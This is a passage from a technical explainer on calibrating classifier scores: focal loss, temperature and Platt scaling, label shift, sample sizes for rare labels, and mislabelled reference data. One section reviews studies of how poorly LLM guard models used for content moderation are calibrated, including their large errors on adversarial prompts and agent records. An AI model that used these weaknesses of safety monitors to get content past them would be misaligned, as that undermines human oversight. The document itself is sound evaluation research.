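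*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) explains how focal loss can reduce this gap. If 80 of 100 training examples that the network can't tell apart are positive, focal loss with an exponent of 2 is lowest at a score of about 0.62, not 0.8. The paper proves that focal loss is equivalent to applying a fixed function that makes the score more confident, here raising it from 0.62 to 0.8, and then applying a strictly proper loss to the result. Training brings the more confident score close to the frequency in the training data, but the classifier outputs the original score.

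For a yes-or-no label, raising the score is almost the same as multiplying the logit by 0.95γ + 0.85, where γ is the focal loss exponent. With γ = 2 the factor is 2.75, so focal loss behaves much like a proper loss followed by temperature scaling that divides every logit by 2.75. Suppose memorising the training data would have led a model to give a score of 0.99 to new inputs of which only 80% are positive. Dividing the logit by 2.75 lowers that score to 0.84. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) supports this result with a theoretical explanation of why focal loss produces less confident predictions than cross-entropy.

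Unlike in ordinary temperature scaling, the developer fixes the amount of correction before training, without knowing how overconfident the network will be. Komisarenko and Kull note that networks trained with cross-entropy often need a temperature between 1.5 and 3, so 2.75 is a reasonable guess but not always a good one. On the development set of hospital records, Henning and colleagues found that BiomedBERT's error on frequent codes was 17.1 points with cross-entropy, 12.6 with an exponent of 1, 12.1 with 2 and 14.7 with 3.

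This account can also explain the opposite result in image tagging, where Cheng and Vasconcelos found focal loss worse calibrated than cross-entropy. Undoing its bias with a formula nearly halved its error on MS-COCO. If the bias had been offsetting overconfidence, undoing it should have made calibration worse, so it seems their network was not overconfident enough to need it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also found that undoing the bias improved probability estimates on their benchmarks. A developer can't tell from the loss alone which case applies, and has to measure the scores on held-out data. Temperature or Platt scaling can then use that data to set the amount of correction, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

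### Classifiers with very many labels

Ullah and colleagues compared nine extreme classifiers on seven datasets. Most of the transformer-based networks were overconfident, while linear models and models that arrange the labels in a tree were underconfident. On a dataset of 13,330 product categories, calibration error on the top five labels ranged from 2.7% to 58.4%. The highest error came from a linear model. The researchers had rescaled its raw scores, which were not designed as probabilities, to between 0 and 1.

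They then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, the curve-fitting method that Jigsaw used for Perspective. This reduced the top-five error to less than 1% in every case. Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, left errors of 1.6% to 8.1% on the two datasets where they tried both. The product dataset with 670,091 labels had about 765,000 top-five scores, enough to fit a flexible curve without memorising the data. With a few hundred scores, Platt scaling would be safer.

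Two features of the study make these results look better than a user should expect. The researchers fitted each curve on part of the test set and checked it on the rest, so the fitting and checking data came from the same source. They also fitted one curve for all labels. If labels A and B get a score of 0.7 equally often, but A is correct 50% of the time and B 90%, a shared curve leaves both scores at 0.7 and the pooled error at zero. Ullah and colleagues list the calibration of individual labels as future work.

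Recalibrating worked better than changing the loss. On the dataset with 670,091 labels, focal loss reduced Renee's top-five calibration error from 15.5% to 11.3%, but the share of correct labels among the top five fell from 40.5% to 28.8%. The asymmetric loss raised the error to 27.3% and lowered the share of correct labels to 37.7%. Isotonic regression with a single shared curve reduced the error to 0.05% and left the ranking of labels almost unchanged.

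### How many examples a rare label needs

Checking each label separately requires enough examples of each label, but a random sample contains few examples of rare labels. The 3,372 hospital records in the MIMIC-III test set contain an average of 1.2 examples of each rare code. The product dataset with 670,091 labels has about the same number per label. One or two examples are too few to estimate a frequency reliably, regardless of how the scores are binned.

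The standard error of the observed frequency f in a bin of n inputs is √(f(1 − f)/n). With 50 inputs and a frequency near 0.5, it is about 0.07, so a calibrated classifier could easily show a frequency of 0.4 or 0.6. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs.

Because only 0.48% of texts in OpenAI's traffic are violent, getting even 50 texts into a middle bin requires labeling a large random sample. Suppose a tenth of the violent texts score close to 0.5. If the bin is calibrated, 25 of its 50 texts are violent, so the whole sample must contain 250 violent texts. That takes about 52,000 randomly drawn texts. Reducing the standard error in the bin to 0.02 would require labeling about 650,000.

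Chance also inflates measured calibration error, because the formula uses absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 50 inputs in each bin near 0.5 would have an average measured gap of about 0.056. For a bin of five inputs scored 0.8, the smallest bin size that Henning and colleagues aim for, the average gap would be 0.13. If those five are the label's only positive predictions and the negative bin is perfect, the label's measured error would average about 6.6 points, more than the 5.4 points measured for BERT with focal loss on the news test set.

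In the development set of 2,315 news stories, rare topics had an average of 4 examples, and focal loss had a larger error on them than cross-entropy (13.2 points against 11.2). In the test set, rare topics had an average of 1,599 examples, and focal loss had the smaller error (6.3 against 8.3). The comparison isn't exact because the classifiers for the test had slightly more training data, but a developer who had only the development set would probably have concluded that focal loss doesn't help with rare topics.

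Sampling by score greatly reduces the number of texts that need labeling. Calibration concerns how often a label applies to inputs with a given score, so a developer can draw 100 texts at random from those that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and compare the fraction that have the label with the average score of all 100. The standard error of that fraction is at most 0.05, and covering five such ranges takes 500 labeled texts instead of tens of thousands. The texts must come from the traffic that the classifier will handle, and only the score may influence which ones the developer picks.

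Calibration remains difficult to check in the lowest score range. At OpenAI's rate, a million texts contain 4,800 violent ones. If 990,000 texts score close to zero and one in a thousand of them is violent, the classifier has missed 990 violent texts, about a fifth of the total. Yet a sample of 100 texts from that range would contain no violent ones about nine times out of ten.

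## Do calibrated scores stay calibrated on new data?

A calibrated score can become wrong without any change to the model. Suppose a developer calibrates a harassment classifier on posts that users have reported, and a platform then runs it on every post. Harassment is rarer among all posts than among reported ones, so fewer than 80% of the posts scored 0.8 will be harassment. OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration when the model is updated, and a change in traffic can also make recalibration necessary.

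### A changed base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input carries a label are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such an input is among those with the label than among those without it. If only the base rate changes, and inputs with and without the label otherwise look the same as before, the likelihood ratio stays the same. Then

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

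where π_old and π_new are the old and new base rates. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so the change adds the same constant to every logit for that label.

This situation is called label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of a disease outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a person with those symptoms is more likely to have it.

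Markov and colleagues used an earlier model to help select texts for labelling. Self-harm content made up 1.85% of those texts, but only 0.09% of texts drawn at random from OpenAI's traffic. The base-rate odds fall from 0.01885 to 0.00090, so the odds for every text shrink by a factor of about 21. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 0.43. If the score was calibrated on the selected texts, only about 30% of the random texts that score 0.9 contain self-harm content.

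The constant differs between labels. For harassment, whose base rate fell from 6.41% to 0.55%, a score of 0.9 would correspond to 0.42. The constant also depends on a base rate that is hard to measure when the label is rare. Elsewhere in the same paper, Markov and colleagues put self-harm at 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and at that rate a score of 0.9 would correspond to 0.16.

This example illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate the error of the model OpenAI deployed. Markov and colleagues chose some of the texts because the earlier model had scored them highly or close to 0.5, so the texts without self-harm in that batch probably looked more like self-harm than ordinary texts do, which breaks the assumption behind the formula. Choosing texts only by a classifier's own score wouldn't affect its calibration, because it doesn't change how often the label applies at each score. OpenAI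 also trained the deployed model on public and synthetic texts.

A changed base rate doesn't affect the order of a label's scores, so a platform that sends its 200 highest-scoring posts to moderators can ignore the change. A platform that uses a threshold can move it instead of correcting the scores. To flag every text with at least a 5% chance of containing self-harm, it would set the threshold on the old scores at 0.52. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that calibration degrades faster than accuracy when the data change, possibly because the order of the scores can stay the same.

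### What each recalibration method can correct

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, Platt scaling also adds a constant, and isotonic regression fits a never-decreasing curve to the observed labels. Suppose four equally large groups of inputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the label applies to 10%, 50%, 30% and 80% of them. The middle two frequencies are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them and assigns 0.4 to both groups. Isotonic regression can correct a distortion of any shape that preserves the order of the scores, but it can also give inputs with different scores the same calibrated score, as it does here.

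A developer can fit any of these methods once for all labels or separately for each label. For a service with 13 categories, a shared temperature is one constant, while separate Platt scaling uses 26. A shared fit needs fewer examples but, like the single curve that Ullah and colleagues fitted, does not correct opposite errors on different labels.

Temperature scaling can't undo a change in the base rate, because it divides every logit by the same positive number, which never changes a logit's sign. In the self-harm example, a score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, which should fall to −3.04 but stays at 0 at any temperature. A score of 0.9 should fall to 0.30, but its logit is positive, so temperature scaling can't bring it below 0.5. The table compares the correct values with the effect of a temperature of 2.

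| Score calibrated at a 1.85% base rate | Correct probability at 0.09% | Score after a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Temperature scaling lowers the high scores, as it should, but it also raises the low ones, which were already too high. Subtracting 3.04 from every logit gives the middle column exactly.

Temperature scaling can leave a bias even when the data haven't changed. Alexandari and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, each class's average score differed from its true share after temperature scaling. Adding a constant for each class removed much of the difference. For a yes-or-no label, temperature scaling with an added constant is the same as Platt scaling.

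Platt scaling includes the necessary shift as a constant, but that constant is fitted to the base rate of the calibration data. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression adapts if the base rate later changes. A developer has to either refit them on labelled examples from the new data or add the log of the ratio of new to old base-rate odds to the calibrated logit. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) proves that, with a good enough estimate of how the label rates changed, this kind of correction makes the scores approach perfect calibration on the new data as the number of samples grows.

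### Estimating the new base rate without labels

If label shift holds, a developer can estimate the new base rate from the scores alone. Alexandari and colleagues do this with a procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It uses the old base rate as the first estimate. Each round adjusts every score on the new data to the current estimate, then takes the average adjusted score as the next estimate. The rounds repeat until the estimate converges.

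Suppose a classifier calibrated at a base rate of 50% gives every input either 0.9 or 0.1, and the true rate in a new stream is 10%. Then 18% of the new inputs score 0.9, and the average score, 0.244, is the first estimate of the new base rate. Adjusting the scores to that rate turns 0.9 into 0.74 and 0.1 into 0.03, which lowers the average to 0.162. Repeating the adjustment gives 0.132, and the estimates converge to 0.10. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this procedure can't get stuck at a wrong local optimum. In their tests on images, including eye scans for diabetic damage, it beat two methods that require retraining the classifier, provided they had first recalibrated the scores with a method that includes a constant for each class.

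The procedure depends on calibrated scores, which is a serious limitation for rare labels. At a base rate of 0.09%, calibrated scores average 0.0009. If the texts without self-harm scored too high by 0.001 on average, the average score would more than double, and the estimated base rate could be far too high. The procedure also can't detect that the inputs have changed. New slang for self-harm, for example, may lower the scores of texts that contain it, and the estimated base rate would then fall even if the true one hadn't.

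### Liu and colleagues' test of guard models

Guard models are language models that check what users ask an AI assistant and what it replies. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of how well these models are calibrated, covering nine models and twelve datasets. They excluded commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

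A guard model writes its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues took the logits for the two words, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and applied a softmax, which for two logits equals a sigmoid of their difference:

e^u / (e^u + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s))).

Guard-model scores therefore respond to a changed base rate as the sigmoid scores of a multi-label classifier do, and the same corrections apply. The test covers only the safe-or-unsafe verdict because the models and datasets use different harm categories.

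The ECE of Llama-Guard, Meta's first guard model, ranged from 9.0% to 68.1% across seven sets of user prompts. The table lists the sets, sorted by the share of prompts that are unsafe. The last column shows the ECE of WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, after a correction called contextual calibration. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Unsafe prompts | Llama-Guard | WildGuard | WildGuard, corrected |
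|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13 | 11.0 | 19.8 | 39.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31 | 9.0 | 33.8 | 58.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 44 | 28.6 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| XSTest | 44 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| Aegis | 65 | 29.6 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 32.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench | 100 | 68.1 | 6.3 | 0.1 |

Llama-Guard's error tends to rise with the share of unsafe prompts, while WildGuard's tends to fall. The base rate could explain this if Llama-Guard's scores are calibrated for data with few unsafe prompts and WildGuard's for data with many. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-Guard's error on HarmBench is twice its error on SimpleSafetyTests, though every prompt in both is unsafe. Llama-Guard classified about half of the HarmBench prompts as safe.

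The 68.1% also overstates the error a platform would see, because it was measured only on unsafe prompts and platforms also receive safe ones. When every prompt is unsafe, the only calibrated score is 1, so any lower score counts as an error.

Averaged over the datasets, the lowest calibration errors were 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for replies, from MD-Judge. Several of the models were overconfident, with most of their predictions above 90% confidence. Errors were generally larger on adversarially written prompts, and they also depended on which assistant had written the reply. In one test, Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on 69 replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on 45 replies from Solar, though some of that difference may be chance because the samples were small.

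### Recalibrating the guard models

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest and used it on all the other datasets. Llama-Guard's error on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Its average over the seven prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and its error on OpenAI Moderation rose from 9.0% to 12.0%. The method did somewhat better on replies, where Llama-Guard's average fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but the error of MD-Judge, which was not overconfident before, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

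Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as a bias to remove. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, this adds a constant to the logit. WildGuard gave a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199.

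Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for every guard except WildGuard, whose average rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. As the last column of the table shows, the large upward shift in WildGuard's scores nearly eliminates its error on the two datasets where every prompt is unsafe, but raises it to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe. Because any upward shift lowers the error on those two of the seven prompt datasets, the improved averages for the other guards are weaker evidence than they seem. There is also no reason to expect a guard's response to an empty message to indicate how common unsafe prompts are in a particular stream.

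Fitting on similar data helped more. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard's error on the test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the temperature from XSTest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a result that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new data can recover most of the lost calibration. The guards still had errors of 16% to 20%, so this isn't always true, at least when the correction is a single temperature, which can't shift the logits.

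### Newer guard models

More recent guards can be well calibrated on some data. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. For a guard that reasons before answering, 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

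Calibration still varies widely between datasets. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing guards and one of their own on seven datasets. Alibaba's largest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 3.2% on one dataset and 26.9% on another. Llama Guard 4 averaged 12.7%, worse than the 9.5% for its predecessor, Llama Guard 3. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training for robustness cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on BeaverTails, a set of assistant replies, but left it between 23% and 29%.

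Lek and colleagues' guard, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, 8.8%. It hides words in a text and estimates how likely those words would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe. The logit is the difference between the logarithms of these two likelihoods, so the score is the probability that the text is unsafe only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. In Markov and colleagues' random sample, 3.4% of texts had at least one harm label. At that base rate, a LLaDA-Guard score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of about 0.24, even if both likelihoods were exactly right.

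Published calibration errors for the same guard can differ widely. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report 4.5% in *UNIGUARD*. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for borderline content. Lek and colleagues used its strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and Pham and colleagues probably counted it as safe. If so, most of the difference comes from how they counted borderline content, and a platform that changes its policy on such content would need to recalibrate even if its traffic stayed the same.

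Pham and colleagues tested how guards' calibration changes with the format of the input. On eight sets of ordinary prompts and replies, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 2% to 9%. On records of AI agents using tools, and on tasks where the guard must apply a policy supplied with the input, its ECE was 40% to 49%. It also classified the agent records poorly, with an F1 of only 9.8%. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three unfamiliar benchmarks. Specialised guards did no better outside their speciality. For example, PolicyGuard had an ECE of 15% on its own type of policy task and 45% on agent records.

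The proposed remedy, UniGuard, is the smallest Qwen3Guard, trained further on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a record of one agent and a record of several agents. One part of the training loss compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct answer on the other versions. This part penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the model is 95% confident about a prompt but gives the correct answer an average probability of only 60% on the other versions, the loss pushes its confidence down.

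UniGuard's ECE on the three unfamiliar benchmarks averaged 7.9%. With temperature scaling in place of the new loss term, the average was 18.5%, and with no calibration it was about 30%. F1 was almost the same in all three cases. On the familiar formats, UniGuard's ECE was about the same as the original guard's.

The three benchmarks were closer to UniGuard's training data than to the original guard's, because UniGuard's training included agent records, though in a different layout. Pham and colleagues generated those records with a language model. They don't claim that UniGuard will stay calibrated on new kinds of harm or new tools.

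### Bird recordings from different sites

Most of these tests use a single safe-or-unsafe verdict. Schwinger and colleagues studied distribution shift in multi-label sigmoid classifiers that identify birds in five-second clips. The classifiers were trained mostly on recordings made by pointing a microphone at a bird. The test recordings come from fixed devices that pick up sound from all directions, at sites with different species and background noise.

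Perch v2, the best calibrated of the four classifiers overall, had an ECE of 1.4% on one collection of recordings, SSW, and 22.5% on another, POW. On all the recordings pooled together, its ECE was 0.9%, lower than on any single collection. A likely cause is that pooling adds many clips from places where a species doesn't live, and these easy negatives lower the average error. Opposite errors at different sites can't explain the drop, because Perch v2 scored too low at every site.

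The base rate probably explains part of the variation between sites. POW has about 2,500 labelled calls per hour and SSW about 180, so a classifier whose scores are too low would make larger errors on POW. But the collection with the most calls per hour, NBP, had an ECE of only 3.0%, so other differences must matter too.

Schwinger and colleagues then tried two corrections. They fitted one temperature for all species on POW and applied it everywhere, and they fitted separate corrections for each species on the first ten minutes of recordings from each collection. They measured the results with signed gaps, which are positive when scores are too high and negative when they are too low. A correction fitted at one site can make calibration much worse at another. For the classifier AudioProtoPNet, the shared temperature reduced the gap on SSW from 11.9 points to 0.6 but moved the gap on UHH from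 −1.2 to −12.4.

The local corrections were more reliable, and separate Platt scaling usually did better than separate temperatures. On UHH, Perch v2's gap of −15.9 shrank to −12.3 with temperatures and −2.2 with Platt scaling, as one would expect if much of the error was a shift in the logits. Platt scaling was worse at most sites for ConvNeXt, which also scored too low. Signed gaps make all the corrections look better than they are, because opposite errors on different species can cancel.

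Ten minutes of recordings is 120 clips, which an expert can label with little work. That may be enough for a common bird, but a species that doesn't call in those ten minutes provides no positive examples for calibration. Rare harm categories pose the same problem in moderation.

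## Why a confident score can contradict the reference label

A calibration test treats the reference label as correct. If a classifier scores a post 0.95 for harassment and the dataset lists harassment as absent, the test counts that post against the classifier. Even a calibrated classifier will disagree with the label on about one in twenty of the inputs it scores 0.95. If disagreements are more common than that, the scores may be too high or some labels may be wrong.

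### The model is overconfident

Training on hard labels can push scores too close to 0 or 1, and a classifier can also learn a misleading shortcut. Markov and colleagues found that their moderation models might classify the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training texts containing it were hateful. Earlier versions also classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. An annotator would be right to mark either phrase as harmless, so a conflict with that label is the model's mistake.

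To find such shortcuts, Markov and colleagues deleted pieces of each training text until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised.

### The recorded label is wrong or missing

A common mistake in annotating multi-label data is to leave out a label. Annotators mark the labels they notice, and the dataset records the rest as absent, even if nobody checked them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a careful re-annotation of Pascal VOC, a well-regarded collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects. The new annotations contain 8.0% more objects in the training images and 9.2% more in the validation images. A model that correctly finds one of the missing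 objects counts as wrong under the original labels.

Labels taken from medical reports have a similar problem, because radiologists don't list every finding that is absent from a scan. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu et al., 2026) counted every finding that a report didn't mention as absent. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby et al., 2026) instead recorded "not mentioned" as a separate answer, so a user can tell whether a report ruled out a finding or didn't mention it.

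### The raters were split

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists judged the recorded labels of 120 chest X-rays from each of two public collections. On 20.0% of the images from one collection and 19.2% from the other, only one radiologist agreed with the label.

Many datasets record the majority's answer, which hides the split. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic, and five people chosen at random vote on it. The recorded label is "toxic" if three, four or five of them say so, which has probability

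10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

With 25 raters, the probability that a majority says "toxic" is 0.98. The table gives the result for other shares.

| Share of people who would apply the label | Probability that a majority of 5 applies it | Probability that a majority of 25 applies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |
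| 0.9 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A perfect model of 25-rater majority labels would therefore score this comment 0.98, although three in ten people would not call it toxic. The score is the correct probability that the majority will say "toxic", but it is much higher than the share of people who would say so. Adding raters makes the recorded label more reliable, but it also makes the model's score less informative about disagreement.

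With five raters, the perfect model scores every such comment 0.84, and the recorded label is "not toxic" for 16 in 100 of them. Nobody made a mistake in those 16 cases; the raters who voted happened to be unrepresentative.

A developer who knows the number of raters can use the table in reverse to convert a score of 0.84 into a share of 0.7. This works badly with 25 raters, because every share from 0.7 to 1 corresponds to a score between 0.98 and 1, so a tiny error in the score would produce a large error in the share.

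### Several labels are true but only one was recorded

ImageNet gives each photograph one label out of a thousand. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph correctly labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a computer keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes. They found that 33.3% of the 50,000 validation images had more than one correct label. A test that treats the other 999 classes as absent will count a sigmoid classifier's score of 0.95 for "computer keyboard" on this photograph as a serious error.

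Some datasets have a convention for choosing one label when several are true. RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, generally labels a handwritten letter "handwritten" and not "letter". A model that gives the page a high score for "letter" contradicts the reference label but describes the page correctly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that 1.5% of the pages met the criteria for two or more categories with no consistent convention to decide between them. Among pages labelled "form", the rate was 6.1%.

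### The dataset and the model define the label differently

RVL-CDIP came without definitions of its 16 categories, and scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice". When Larson and Leach wrote criteria for the categories, they assigned cheques to "budget" because cheques were more common there (8.8% of the "budget" pages they reviewed, against 3.8% of the "invoice" pages). Another reader could reasonably have chosen "invoice", and the predictions of a model trained on that reader's labels would contradict Larson and Leach's labels for cheques.

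Yamagishi and colleagues found the same problem in chest CT scans with lymphadenopathy, or abnormally enlarged lymph nodes. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, label 18 findings from radiology reports and compared its answers with the labels in CT-RATE, a public dataset. The two agreed on 96.4% of all labels but only 79.4% of those for lymphadenopathy. In some disputed cases, CT-RATE listed the finding as present although the report mentioned only small lymph nodes.

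Fytas and colleagues show that the same doctors can label a finding differently depending on whether they look at the X-ray or its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A radiologist writing a report usually knows the patient's history, so the report may include a diagnosis that the image alone wouldn't support. The choice of labels changed how the models ranked, and for some findings the model that did best against one set of labels did poorly against the other.

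Moderation services differ in the same way. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective API by area under the precision-recall curve. On texts labelled by OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's model reached 0.74 for violence and Perspective reached 0.52. On comments labelled by Jigsaw's definitions, Perspective reached 0.75 for threats and OpenAI's model reached 0.61. The categories match only roughly, but each service did better on the data labelled by its own definitions.

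### Weighing a score against the recorded label

When a score and a recorded label conflict, you can use their error rates to work out which is more likely to be right. Suppose a model gives a label a probability of 0.95, and annotators record the label as absent for 20% of the inputs that carry it and as present for 2% of the inputs that don't.

Of 1,000 inputs with this score, the label applies to 950. The annotators record it as absent for 190 of those 950 and for 49 of the other 50. So they record the label as absent for 239 inputs, and it actually applies to 190 of them, or 79%.

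Now suppose the model is overconfident, and only 60% of the inputs it scores 0.95 carry the label. Annotators then record the label as absent for 120 of the 600 inputs that carry it and 392 of the 400 that don't, so only 23% of the inputs recorded as lacking the label actually carry it. The annotators are now probably right, even though the score and the recorded label are the same as before. A confident score is therefore a good reason to correct a label only if the score is calibrated.

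With these error rates, a label recorded as absent probably applies if the model's calibrated probability is above 0.83. It takes much stronger evidence to conclude that a label recorded as present is wrong. At a probability of 0.05, 68% of the inputs recorded as having the label do have it, and the record is more likely to be wrong than right only below about 0.02. Where annotators often omit labels but rarely add false ones, reviewers will find more errors by first checking the labels recorded as absent.

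The 0.95 has to be the probability that the label truly applies, but a model calibrated on the flawed records estimates the probability that the label was recorded. If annotators omit 20% of the true labels, an input that certainly carries the label has it recorded only 80% of the time. A model calibrated on those records would never score above 0.8, and it would give an input with a true probability of 0.95 a score of about 0.76. Using 0.76 in the calculation would give 39% instead of 79%. Developers therefore need at least a small set of carefully checked labels for calibration.

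The calculation also assumes that annotators omit obvious and subtle cases equally often. They probably omit obvious cases less often, and a model is likely to be most confident about those. If annotators omit the label for only 5% of the inputs that the model scores 0.95, the 79% falls to 49%, so the model and the annotators are about equally likely to be right when they conflict.

### Using conflicts to find mislabelled examples

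Developers can compare a model's scores with every label in a dataset and have people review the largest disagreements. The model must not have been trained on those labels, because a large network can memorise a wrong label and then reproduce it. Markov and colleagues therefore scored each half of their data with a model trained on the other half. In relabelling the flagged texts, they accepted that up to 70% of the work might go to labels that were already right.

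They also needed a way to check annotators' work on rare categories. In a random sample, annotators and auditors would agree almost every time because nearly all the texts are harmless. So for each category, the auditors looked at ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. The second group helps find labels that the annotators missed.

In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration makes this kind of search more accurate. They used 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by simple rules, such as marking a film review as positive if it contained the word "pleasant". Between 3% and 50% of each dataset's labels were wrong. Four detection methods ranked the labels by how well each one fitted a linear classifier's predictions. They removed the least trusted examples,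 trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured its loss on correctly labelled test data. They repeated the process after calibrating the scores used for detection.

Calibration lowered the test loss on 12 to 16 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detection and calibration methods. One detector, AUM, tracks how far the score for the recorded label exceeds the highest other score during training. Combining AUM with isotonic regression reduced the loss on Amazon reviews from 0.58 to 0.34. A classifier trained only on the correctly labelled reviews reached 0.33, and one trained on all the reviews, including the mislabelled ones, reached 0.63. The same combination lowered the loss by 0.07 or more on seven datasets, all with at least 25% wrong labels, and changed it by 0.02 or less on the other twelve.

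Much of the improvement probably comes from rare classes. Uncalibrated classifiers tend to be underconfident about them, so a label-error detector flags correct labels just because they are rare. In a collection of text messages, 10% of them spam, the uncalibrated detector's five most suspect labels were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, three of the top five labels were wrong, including two spam messages labelled as legitimate. Harmful texts are rare in moderation data, so a developer who deletes suspect examples without calibrating first may lose the examples the classifier most needs.

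A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and more than a few hundred added little. When the calibration labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, calibration made the final classifier worse about as often as it made it better, as one would expect if calibrating on flawed labels fits the scores to those errors. These results don't really support Chibane and colleagues' suggestion that calibration is beneficial in this case. The datasets also have one correct class per example, so the gains may differ in size for multi-label networks.

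### Errors that models learn

Comparing scores with labels is a poor way to find labelling errors that follow a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern. Larson and Leach had seven student volunteers check all 400,000 RVL-CDIP labels over about two years and found that 10.5% were wrong, including 31% of the "letter" labels. Of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" that they could assign to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" will confidently call similar memos letters.

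They then tried confident learning, a standard method that uses a model's predicted probabilities to find wrong labels, on the 40,000 test pages. The reviewers had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or doubtful. With eleven models, confident learning flagged 2.2% to 6.6% of the pages. Between 40% and 57% of the flagged labels were wrong or doubtful, but the method found only 11% to 23% of all such labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) likewise reports that confident learning misses many mislabelled examples, particularly when wrong labels have made the classifier worse.

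A simpler rule flags every page where the model's category differs from the recorded one. It found 24% to 38% of the bad labels, and 38% to 53% of its flags were correct. Better models still miss bad labels. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven, had the highest share of correct flags under confident learning but found the fewest bad labels.

In the extreme case, the classifier and the label make the same error, so they don't conflict. The test set contains 54 placeholder pages that read "image not available". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels called every one of these pages an advertisement, and 43 of the pages were also labeled "advertisement".

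The same thing happens with ImageNet. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the validation images for 625 of its classes. On images where the new annotators found a single label that matched the original, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, was right 96% of the time, compared with 71% for InternVL3.5, a general-purpose model. On the 1,894 images where they found a single label that contradicted the original, EVA-02 was right only 27% of the time, compared with 39% for InternVL3.5. EVA-02 probably did worse on these images because it had learned some of the errors in ImageNet's labels.

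### Who was right when people checked

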